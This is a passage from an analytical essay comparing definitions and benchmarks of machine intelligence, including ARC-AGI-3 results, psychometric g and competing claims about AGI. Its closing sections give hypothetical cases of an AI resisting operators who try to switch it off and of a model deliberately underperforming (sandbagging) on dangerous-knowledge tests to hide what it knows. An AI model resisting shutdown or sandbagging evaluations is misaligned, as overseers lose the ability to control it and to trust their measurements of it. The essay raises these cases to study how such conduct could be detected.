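The formula gives us a unit for knowledge, which we lacked when we tried to divide success by resources. But nobody can calculate the formula's result exactly, because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity. Somebody also still has to choose the scope and the values $\omega_T$. Chollet accepts that these values are subjective, and he claims only that his definition is a useful target for research, not that it is the one true definition.

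*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the definition, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts, with good reason, that the everyday notion reduces to it. A seventy-year-old mathematician may now learn new skills more slowly than her grandchildren, but few people would call her less intelligent than them when she can solve problems they can't understand.

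### From the formula to a test

Chollet also created a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, designed to keep priors and experience the same for everyone so that scores reflect how well each system uses them. It doesn't calculate the formula. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as completing a symmetrical pattern, and apply it to a new grid. The tasks require only knowledge that people seem to have from birth or very early life, such as that objects persist and that small numbers can be compared. No two tasks are the same, and the official ones are secret.

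According to the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, developers scaled up language models by a factor of about 50,000 between 2019 and 2025, but the models' scores on the test rose only from 0 to around 10 per cent. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 76 per cent at a cost of about 200 dollars per task and 88 per cent at over 20,000 dollars per task.

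Models have since nearly solved this test and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, but some of that skill too may come from training on many similar tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that a developer can have a model invent such tasks, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. The foundation believes that models have had such training, whether or not their developers intended it. While solving one task, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think matched numbers to colours exactly as ARC tasks do, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the colours.

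ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. On each turn, it can press one of a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. To win, it has to explore, work out how the game works, guess what the goal is and plan its moves.

The test counts only actions that affect the game, not reasoning or tool use that leaves the game unchanged. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for a level is the number of actions a human needed divided by the number the AI needed, squared, with a maximum of 1. If the human needed 10 actions, an AI that needed 20 scores 25 per cent and one that needed 100 scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. The human standard at launch was the second-best of ten first-time players. This is a demanding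 standard, and OpenAI later estimated that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public games.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) treats using few actions as the same thing as learning efficiently. The two are close, but a player who understands a game perfectly may still plan a long route, and a player who has played similar games may need few actions without learning much.

### The scores in 2026

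Scores on ARC Prize's standard set-up rose from almost nothing to well over half within about six months:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, best in the launch report | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

Astra's result comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which also reports 99.9 per cent for the same model on the same games. The scores differ because of the *harness*, the software that shows the model the game and passes on its moves. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations so that earlier work remains available.

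With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people, even when the systems won. Astra took notes in a shorthand it made up for each game, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. These notes are compact, reusable descriptions of the environment, so they would also count as evidence of intelligence under the representation-based definition.

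ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, while many real problems have neither.

### Where the system ends

The two results, 37 points apart, measure different systems, one with a much better memory than the other. The gap therefore doesn't mean that changing a setting made Astra more intelligent. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter, far more than with maximum effort and the standard harness.

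OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages when the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

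A person who forgot her reasoning after every move would also do badly, and we wouldn't take her score as a measure of how well she normally learns. This is a good reason to count memory as part of the system. ARC Prize also has a good reason to use a plain harness, because engineers can put their own knowledge of a game into the software. The Decoder reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-made harness, scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one.

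In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings available to every user, but not harnesses that were built for the test or that contain knowledge of its format. His formula supports this distinction, since a general memory is part of the learner, while knowledge of the games adds to its priors and should lower its score.

The same question applies to the software project Strands Agents' claim that Claude Opus 5 reached 99.95 per cent with its own harness. Nobody seems to have verified the result independently, and even if it holds, it is a result for the model and harness together. In another experiment, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, and Astra built maze solvers and planners for particular games. These programs are a product of Astra's learning, but comparing it with the human testers isn't fair, because they had no code interpreter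 or even a scratch pad.

### Counting the training

ARC-AGI-3 starts counting actions when the first game begins, but a model can already draw on what it learned in training. Chollet's formula treats this earlier learning as priors, to the extent that it helps with the task. A model that had practised on thousands of similar games would have high priors and face little generalisation difficulty, so finishing new ones in few actions would be weak evidence of efficient learning.

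There is some indirect evidence of this for Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Its improvement over its predecessor was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Witness's creator, Guanghan Ning, thinks this pattern is consistent with the model having trained on similar games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

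ARC Prize tries to keep its games distinct. Its designers treat two games as too similar if a single program could solve both while being at most half as long as two separate programs. This prevents the solution to one game from revealing the solution to another, but it can't stop developers from training on games of their own that resemble both.

People also bring a lifetime of experience to the test, along with whatever evolution gave them. Whether to count earlier learning depends on what we want to know. If a company wants to know how quickly a model will learn an unfamiliar job, it should count from when the model starts the job. If researchers want to know whether a training method learns as efficiently as a child, they should count all the data from the start of training. Astra's score is good evidence that the finished model can learn this kind of game quickly, but it provides very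 little evidence about how efficiently the model was trained.

Chollet's formula counts only information, so it doesn't support his complaint in *Deep Learning with Python* that o3's expensive answers resembled cracking a code with a supercomputer. In his 2019 paper, he mentions that other versions could include computation, time, energy and risk. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't count thinking time either, so a model could reason for a week before each move without lowering its score.

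### Scarce resources and fast adaptation

The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as the ability of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has limited memory, must often answer before it has finished processing, and can encounter problems its designers didn't foresee.

Wang's definition excludes both AIXI, which has unlimited computing power, and Block's lookup table, whose knowledge is already complete. It describes the situation of people and real machines better than Chollet's formula, which allows unlimited thinking. But it doesn't provide a score, so we can't use it to tell which of two adaptive systems is more intelligent.

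Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, propose ranking systems by how fast they acquire new skills. They define *superhuman adaptable intelligence* as the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks humans can't do. Unlike Chollet, they don't want to use human performance as the standard.

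Speed is easier to measure than Kolmogorov complexity, but we have to decide what counts as fast. Suppose one robot learns to fold shirts in an hour by practising 10,000 times in simulation, and another takes two hours but needs only 20 shirts. The second is slower by the clock but probably more efficient by Chollet's standard. A factory with a good simulator might prefer the first, but a surgeon training a robot on patients would certainly prefer the second. We also have to specify the level of skill to be reached, since a system may quickly become mediocre and then stop improving. Goldfeder and colleagues leave open which tasks count as useful, so their measure depends on a choice of purposes too.

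### Is any intelligence general?

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that human intelligence isn't general and that nothing else could be either. Part of their case rests on the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for search methods in 1997. Let $f$ assign a value to each of a finite set of options, and let $y_1, \dots, y_m$ be the values that a method finds in its first $m$ tries. For any two methods $a$ and $b$ that never try the same option twice,

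$$\sum_f P(y_1,\dots,y_m \mid f, a) = \sum_f P(y_1,\dots,y_m \mid f, b)$$

All methods do equally well on average if every possible $f$ has equal weight. Suppose four boxes may each contain a coin, which allows 16 arrangements. You open three and find a coin in each. Two arrangements still fit, one with a coin in the last box and one without. They have equal weight, so the first three coins give you no reason to expect another.

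The theorem depends on giving all problems equal weight, and almost all possible problems are random. Fewer than one in 500 possible 1,000-bit files can be shortened by even 10 bits, whereas Wikipedia compresses very well. The real world is full of regularities, and a method that exploits them can beat other methods on the problems that arise there. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments, so the theorem doesn't apply to their measure. Chollet accepts that real tasks aren't uniformly distributed and concludes from the theorem only that learning requires assumptions about the world.

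Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the 2026 paper, had already disagreed in public with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In a December 2025 post, Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis and Musk argue that the brain is general in the way a Turing machine is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have unlimited time or memory, and that within realistic limits they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

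Each side has a weak argument. Being able to run any program, given unlimited time and memory, is no sign of intelligence, because a cheap home computer could do the same. The fraction of all possible problems a system can learn to solve is also a poor measure, because most of those problems are random lists of answers that can only be memorised, and being unable to learn them does not show a lack of intelligence.

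Better evidence that people are specialised comes from problems with clear rules. Chollet notes that people are very good at finding a short route through a small set of points. When researchers asked for the longest route instead, people did worse than one of the simplest rules, always going to the farthest unvisited point. People also struggle to pack shapes in four dimensions. So human intelligence covers a wide range of problems but has gaps.

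Goldfeder and colleagues also cite Magnus Carlsen, the world's best chess player, who loses to computers. His losses show that people can be poor at a task by a machine's standard, but generality depends on how many different things a system can learn, not on whether it is the best at each. They also expect specialised systems to outperform general ones because limited resources go further on fewer tasks. Results on ARC-AGI-3 are slight evidence against this. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best AI system in the 2025 preview was a purpose-built learner that scored 12.58 per cent. Astra, a general-purpose model, has since done far better, though on a different set of games.

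### Learning with fixed weights

A language model whose weights no longer change seems to fail any definition of intelligence based on learning. Chollet's framework separates the intelligent system, which learns, from the *skill program* it produces. In his example, the intelligent system is an algorithm that trains a network to play games, and the finished network is only its product. In *Deep Learning with Python*, he calls a trained network a static database. He says that when a language model seems to learn from examples in its prompt, it is retrieving a small program it memorised in training.

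But the same framework describes an intelligent system as anything that updates a state after each piece of feedback and uses that state to choose how to act. A language model's state can include its *context*, the text and stored reasoning available to it. If the model discovers in a new game that blue doors open only from the left, the discovery goes into the context and changes the model's later moves, although its weights stay the same. The model and its context together therefore qualify as a learning system. Chollet himself saw signs of genuine intelligence in o3, whose weights also didn't change while it worked on a task.

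Even if such a model only combines programs it already has, that would not clearly distinguish it from people, since *Deep Learning with Python* also describes human intelligence as recombining ideas from past experience. The important question is how new the combinations can be. Astra's results count against the strong claim that such models cannot handle anything unfamiliar, unless its training included games much like those in the test.

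A fixed-weight model also loses what it has learned when its context disappears. After finishing a hundred games in separate conversations, it is no better prepared for the next one than it was for the first, unless somebody saves its notes. A person would have learned something about games in general. Chollet's formula doesn't penalise the model for this because, for simplicity, the formula resets every system before each new task. He says it could be extended to learning over a lifetime, and that version would include the person's advantage.

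## General intelligence measured against human abilities

Public arguments about machine intelligence mostly concern whether a system can do what people can do. To settle one, we need a list of human abilities and a rule for comparing machines with that list. Psychologists have worked on the list for more than a century, mainly by studying how people's scores on different tests correlate.

### How psychologists arrived at g

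In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even if the tests seemed to have little in common. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than average to be good at puzzles with shapes. Spearman proposed that a single factor, *g*, accounts for these positive correlations. In the simplest version, the score of person $i$ on test $j$ is

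$$z_{ij} = \lambda_j\, g_i + e_{ij}$$

where $z_{ij}$ is measured relative to the group's average, $g_i$ is the person's position on the general factor, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the test depends on that factor, and $e_{ij}$ is everything else. If the leftover parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their $\lambda$s. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for shape puzzles and 0.6 for mental arithmetic. The three correlations are then 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. Psychologists work in the other direction, from the correlations to the $\lambda$s.

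According to David Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one component, called *g*, typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in people's scores on a set of tests. This is one of the most reliable findings in psychology. The *g* factors from independently designed sets of tests correlate with each other at above 0.95, and *g* predicts job performance, education and health.

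It also leaves a lot of variation unexplained. Some people are better with words than their general level would suggest, and others are better with shapes. The *Cattell-Horn-Carroll* (CHC) theory therefore arranges abilities in three layers. The top layer is *g*. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and comprehension-knowledge (what a person has learned). The bottom layer contains more than 80 narrow abilities, such as spotting the rule behind a series. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists sixteen broad abilities from the psychologist Kevin McGrew's version of the theory, including smell, touch and the speed of bodily movement.

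### Why g is not a quantity inside one person

*g* is calculated entirely from differences between people. If everyone on an island were equally good at everything, their scores wouldn't vary, so there would be no correlations and no *g*, even though each of them could think as well as anyone elsewhere. If everyone's scores rose by ten points, the correlations would stay the same. A person's *g* score describes their standing relative to others, so it is more like being in the tallest tenth of the population than being 190 centimetres tall.

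Something inside people may still produce the correlations. Krakauer separates *psychometric g*, the statistical pattern, from *psychological g*, a single capacity that would explain it, such as faster processing in the brain. The pattern doesn't prove that such a capacity exists. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson suggested that each test draws on many small processes and that any two tests share some of them. If each test uses a random 50 of 100 unrelated processes, two tests will share about 25, which gives a correlation of about 0.5. With five such tests, a single component would account for about 60 per cent of the variation, even though no process is general.

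A general factor in a group of machines doesn't show that any of them is generally intelligent. Among twenty pocket calculators with chips of different speeds, the ones that are quick at addition will also be quick at division and square roots. One factor will therefore account for nearly all the variation in their speed, but none of them can do anything except arithmetic.

Machines' abilities may also be grouped differently from ours. George Musser's Scientific American report, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), notes that people with brain damage can lose language and still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. According to Agüera y Arcas, language models have no such clean separation between language and other abilities.

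A test may also measure different things in people and machines. Raven's matrices measure reasoning in people because nearly everyone taking the test can see the shapes. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the same puzzles as text instead of pictures, so low scores on the pictures were partly due to poor visual perception.

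### A general factor in language models

Krakauer, who earlier described intelligence as making hard problems easy, treated language models as if they were people taking a set of mental tests. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Developers rarely report every benchmark, so 58 per cent of the scores were missing. Eight benchmarks had enough scores to compare, and all 28 correlations between them were positive, averaging 0.82.

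He then analysed the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and difficult science. One component, which he calls *G*, accounted for 90 per cent of the variation. That is far more than in people, partly because newer models are better at everything. When Krakauer removed the steady improvement over time, the figure fell to 77 per cent. An earlier analysis of 591 models by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found 66 per cent. They prefer to call the factor general *achievement*, because it looks more like acquired knowledge than fluid reasoning.

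The "fall" in Krakauer's title is a drop in how much of the variation in benchmark scores *G* accounted for. On the five benchmarks, the figure was 92 per cent among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77 per cent among those released from April to September 2024. He attributes the drop to companies specialising, for instance in coding or in models that reason at length. On four of the benchmarks, the figure for later models was only 64 per cent, which might mean that a second general factor had appeared.

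The evidence for a fall is weak. Each of the two main periods has seven models, and the latest has four, too few for any statistical test. Krakauer's checks did not confirm a second factor in any of the groups large enough to test. Average scores also rose from 59 to 80 per cent between the two main periods. As models approach full marks, their scores differ less and chance accounts for more of the remaining differences, which would lower the correlations even if the models had not become more specialised.

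Krakauer also finds that after he removes *G*, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks are negative, with the ten averaging −0.24. He interprets this as evidence of trade-offs, such as between knowledge and coding. But the method itself produces negative correlations. All five benchmarks count almost equally towards *G*, so removing it leaves roughly how far each result is above or below that model's own average. For every model, those differences must add up to about zero. With five benchmarks that vary equally, the average correlation must therefore be exactly −0.25, whatever the models are like. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative: competition mathematics with difficult science, and school arithmetic with coding.

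Krakauer argues that if models were approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single component should account for more and more of their performance. That follows if "general" has its psychometric meaning, which he rightly says AI researchers have mostly ignored, but not if AGI means what most people use it to mean. If every model could do everything a person can, their scores would barely differ, and *G* would vanish as it does on the island.

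### Ten abilities at ten per cent each

Definitions of AGI usually compare a single system's performance with people's. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define it as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". They take their list of abilities from CHC theory but do not use its *g*. McGrew, a co-author, lists sixteen broad abilities. The paper leaves out six, mostly sensory and physical ones, and rearranges the rest into ten, each worth 10 per cent of an "AGI score".

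| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images | 2% | 4% |
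| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from experience | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling fluently, without inventing things | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

No ability can count for more than 10 per cent of the score, so superhuman mathematics doesn't make up for a poor memory, which is sensible when measuring breadth. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against "capability contortions", in which a strength hides a weakness. For example, a model may seem to remember a project because its whole record fits into the model's context, but this stops working once the project lasts for weeks. Krakauer takes nearly the opposite view of external aids, and compares testing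 a model without its tools to forbidding a literate person to write anything down.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable. For instance, they split long-term storage and retrieval into two abilities, while McGrew lists it as one. If we merged the two and weighted the resulting nine abilities equally, GPT-5 would score 61 per cent and GPT-4 28 per cent. This choice matters little compared with the decision to add up the scores at all. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, and concede that a system with 90 per cent overall but no long-term storage would have a form of amnesia. If we took the engine comparison literally and used the lowest of the ten scores, both models would get zero.

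The score proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues is more useful for finding gaps in a system's abilities than for deciding whether the system is generally intelligent. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, graduated from Radcliffe College in 1904 and wrote several books. She would have scored at most 80 per cent, because visual and auditory processing make up 20 per cent of the total. So a score of 100 per cent can't be necessary for general intelligence, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that it represents mastery beyond what a college degree requires.

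It may also miss some gaps, because factor analysis detects only abilities in which people differ. If nearly every adult can do something equally well, that ability produces no factor, although a machine may lack it. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this problem by adding questions that few adults would get wrong, such as what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition also doesn't specify whether a system qualifies if it shows its abilities only when prompted.

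The definition has been useful for forecasting because it gives people a shared target. In October 2025, Khoja, who co-wrote it, estimated a 50 per cent chance that a publicly released model would score above 95 per cent by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. He expected long-term memory storage to need a breakthrough and most of the rest to need only ordinary engineering. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

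### Levels and profiles

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed separating how well a system performs from how many kinds of task it can handle. They compare performance with that of skilled adults:

- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better.
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile.
- Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile.
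- Superhuman: better than everyone.

Each level has a narrow and a general version. According to *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), Deep Blue is a narrow virtuoso. Early chatbots were emerging AGI, since they could attempt almost any task but not do it reliably. Morris and colleagues include learning new skills among the tasks but exclude physical tasks.

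Whether a system counts as generally intelligent depends heavily on which people it is compared with. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "AGI" for roughly median human-level intelligence and treats this as equivalent to "Competent AGI", which is defined by the median skilled adult. These standards can be very different. Most adults can't program, so a system could beat the median human at programming by writing ten lines that work, but it would have to do a professional's job to match the median skilled programmer. A forecast of when AGI will arrive could therefore be right by one standard and wrong by the other.

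Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), propose a finer scale of generality because they think "narrow" and "general" are too crude to predict a system's effects. At the lowest level, a system can't perform any task. At the next, it masters one task, such as a single game, but can't transfer its skill even to similar games. One level higher, it masters a set of related tasks, such as board games. The scale doesn't require comparison with humans, though someone must still decide which tasks are related. The regulators and safety teams it serves also need to know how much a system can affect its surroundings, how complex its goals can be and how independently it acts, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate these separately. A general system that can only give advice may need less oversight than a specialised one that controls a power station.

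Google DeepMind's more recent proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), divides general intelligence into ten faculties. According to *Gubernaut* (2026), these include perception, attention, memory, learning, reasoning and social cognition. Researchers would give a system and a group of people the same tasks, which the system can't have trained on. They would then plot where the system falls among the people on each faculty, without assigning it a level. The framework is purely behavioural: it measures what the system does, not how it works inside. Shane Legg, a co-author, also helped define universal intelligence, which makes no reference to humans.

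A profile of this kind is useful to a laboratory that wants to know what to improve, and it avoids the misleading total. We can't tell from the profile alone whether a system is AGI, since someone would also have to set a minimum for each faculty. Social cognition is a separate item on DeepMind's list, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues spread it across common sense, reasoning and reading faces. A system with poor social skills would therefore look much worse on DeepMind's profile.

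### Work, profit and a contract

OpenAI's Charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This covers abilities that employers and customers pay for, but not unpaid ones such as looking after one's own children or solving puzzles for fun. It also places no conditions on how a system learned its job. The definition suits investors, as well as governments that want to plan for unemployment.

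Which work is valuable changes over time, partly because of machines. Companies once paid rooms full of people to do arithmetic by hand. Calculators made that work nearly worthless, so outperforming people at it now has little economic value. A definition based on current wages could therefore classify the same system differently in ten years.

The definition also had legal consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft. When Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, its licence covered only technology that fell short of AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the claim.

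The companies then adopted a financial test, according to a 2024 TechCrunch report cited by Hendrycks and colleagues. They considered AGI to be an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. The test makes sense in a contract because accountants can check a profit more easily than a court can judge whether a machine outperforms humans. But it is a very poor definition of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. Profit also depends on competitors. If three companies released equally good systems and started a price war, perhaps none of the systems would qualify, even though any of them would have qualified without the other two.

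In October 2025, the companies announced new terms that required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would no longer lose its rights to OpenAI's models after such a declaration and would keep them until 2032. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. The announcement did not include the test the panel would apply.

### The claims of September 2026

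OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Axios cautioned that nobody yet knew how well the model would do advanced real-world tasks without critical errors. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said AGI had arrived.

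The AGI Society, a research organisation, reviewed these statements a week later in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It found that neither man had given a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted. It therefore assessed Astra against many of the tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game. One is a list of ten very different tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would treat success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality.

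The review also distinguishes evidence about Astra from evidence about other systems. Within days of the statements, OpenAI announced a possible proof that would solve a famous mathematical problem about fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it, so the result isn't evidence that Astra could have found the proof itself.

Musser's report covers people who define general intelligence in different ways. Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. He treats generality and level of ability as separate, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while an early language model was general but barely articulate. Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher, expects a truly intelligent system to learn and reason much better than people after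 reading far less. Ben Goertzel, a pioneer of the field, finds that Astra is faster than he is but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark.

The consultancy Forrester also says that AGI exists, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Its first stage, "competent AGI", requires a system to act effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. That is a strange use of "general", and the requirement is much less demanding than the one for "competent" in Morris and colleagues' levels.

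| Definition | What it requires | Does Astra qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas | An open-ended range of tasks | Yes, as did much older models |
| Morris and colleagues, Emerging | An unskilled person's level at a wide range of tasks | Yes, as did much older models |
| Forrester, first stage | Effective work in one domain under supervision | Yes |
| Morris and colleagues, Competent | The median skilled adult's level at most non-physical tasks | Not shown |
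| OpenAI's Charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Not shown |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks on ten abilities | No published score |
| Bach | Better learning than people, from much less reading | No |

The "not shown" entries matter most because they include OpenAI's own published definition. The company reports that Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, but 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. These uneven scores don't establish whether Astra outperforms people at most paid work, since people might score even lower on some of the tests.

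Astra's near-perfect result on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't settle the question. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh says the test measures fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation, which are only part of human intelligence. He doubts there will ever be a single test for AGI, because it is supposed to be general.

### Is the human yardstick arbitrary?

Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point", since nothing suggests that people are as intelligent as anything can be. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) objects that "human-level" isn't a definite point, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and nobody has agreed on which tasks to use or how to combine them. Majumdar also argues that human intelligence isn't general, since people are adapted to a narrow range of tasks, and concludes that "human-level" is a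 sociological comparison rather than a definition.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, so anyone who wants to make the idea precise has to start there. This is a good reason to study people, but a weaker reason to define general intelligence by their abilities. Krakauer cites evidence of a general factor in mice, so humans aren't the only example in the psychometric sense. Agüera y Arcas would say that language models are another example in the sense of breadth. Even if humans were the only example, we still wouldn't know which of their features are essential to intelligence. If the only bird anyone had seen were a swan, they might put white feathers in the definition of a bird. Hendrycks and colleagues include hearing music and moving a mouse pointer quickly, which are normal for people but hardly essential to intelligence.

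Majumdar's complaint about vagueness is easier to answer. "The median score of 1,000 university graduates, without tools, on these tasks" is a definite standard, and DeepMind's plan to test people alongside machines would provide one. The choice of graduates and tasks is still arbitrary. Horsepower is also based on an arbitrary choice, but engineers can use it to compare engines because an engine's power is a single quantity. Because a machine's abilities aren't a single quantity, two systems can each be better than a person in different ways, and we can't use the human standard to determine which is more intelligent.

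Comparing AI with humans would be useful even if humans weren't the only example of general intelligence, because schools, jobs and laws assume that certain things require a person, and those assumptions fail when a machine can do them. But important changes could come before a machine matches people at everything. *From AGI to ASI* predicts that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues note that an AI able to create a pandemic pathogen, or one able to attack a country's power grid, could arrive before AGI. Either could be extremely dangerous even if it scored very low on long-term memory.

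## Which definition fits which question about advanced AI

The five definitions suit different questions, and the seven hard cases show where they give different results. The table shows how much intelligence each system has under each definition or, for the person given a fortune, whether her intelligence changes.

| Case | Representation | Prediction | Goals | Efficient learning | Human abilities |
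|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Almost none | None | Almost none | None | None |
| Bacterium | A little | A little | A little | Almost none | None |
| Chess program | Almost none, since engineers supplied its representation | Almost none outside chess | Low | Almost none | Very low |
| Giant lookup table | None or almost none | High, unless its size counts | High | None | High on typed tasks |
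| Paralysed person | Full | Full | Full if we score his policy, none if we score results | Full | Full, but tests can't show it |
| Person given a fortune | No change | No change, or higher in Chen's extended version | No change if we score her policy, higher if we score results | No change | No change |
| Language model with fixed weights | High if it models new problems | High | High | Some, until its context disappears | Uneven, with no long-term storage |

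The definitions disagree most about the lookup table. Its answers count under the goal-based definition but not under the learning-based one, because it had all of them from the start. The language model does worst under definitions that count lasting memory. The goal-based definition gives two answers for both the paralysed person and the person given a fortune, depending on whether we score how the person chooses actions or what those actions achieve.

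Prediction is the easiest of the five to measure, and developers can use it to compare similar models during training. The other four are more useful for questions people outside a laboratory tend to ask.

### Could it defeat human efforts to stop it?

Suppose a company wants to switch off the system that runs its servers, and the system's goal requires it to stay on. The company needs to know whether the system would succeed in staying on, and the goal-based definition addresses this directly. MIRI prefers this definition partly because people usually care more about how well an AI will perform than about how it does so. For example, a lookup table that could block every attempt to switch it off would be as hard to stop as a machine that thought.

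An average over many environments can be misleading here. A system that is very bad at most tasks but very good at breaking into computers would get a low score for universal intelligence, but the company should still worry about it. The relevant environments are those in which people are trying to stop the system.

Resources also have to count, even if they don't make a system more intelligent. An inefficient system with a huge data centre may beat its operators when an efficient one on a laptop would lose. For this question, the company should measure what the system can achieve with the money, computers and passwords it has or could get.

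### Will it cope outside its training, and does it know more than it says?

A good score measures how a system did in the situations the testers tried. The networks trained on shortest routes through Manhattan almost always chose legal turns but failed on detours. The test with two routes to the same corner exposed this weakness. Someone who wants to know how a system will handle unfamiliar situations therefore has good reason to study its representations.

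The representation-based definition is even more useful if a system might be hiding what it knows. Suppose a developer gives a model 100 questions about making poisons, each with four possible answers. Guessing would get about 25 right. If the model gets only 10, it is almost certainly avoiding the right answers, since a guesser would do that badly only about once in 7,300 tests. But if it deliberately scores 25, its score is no different from a guesser's. To find out what it knows, researchers would have to look for the correct answers in its activations or get it to try harder.

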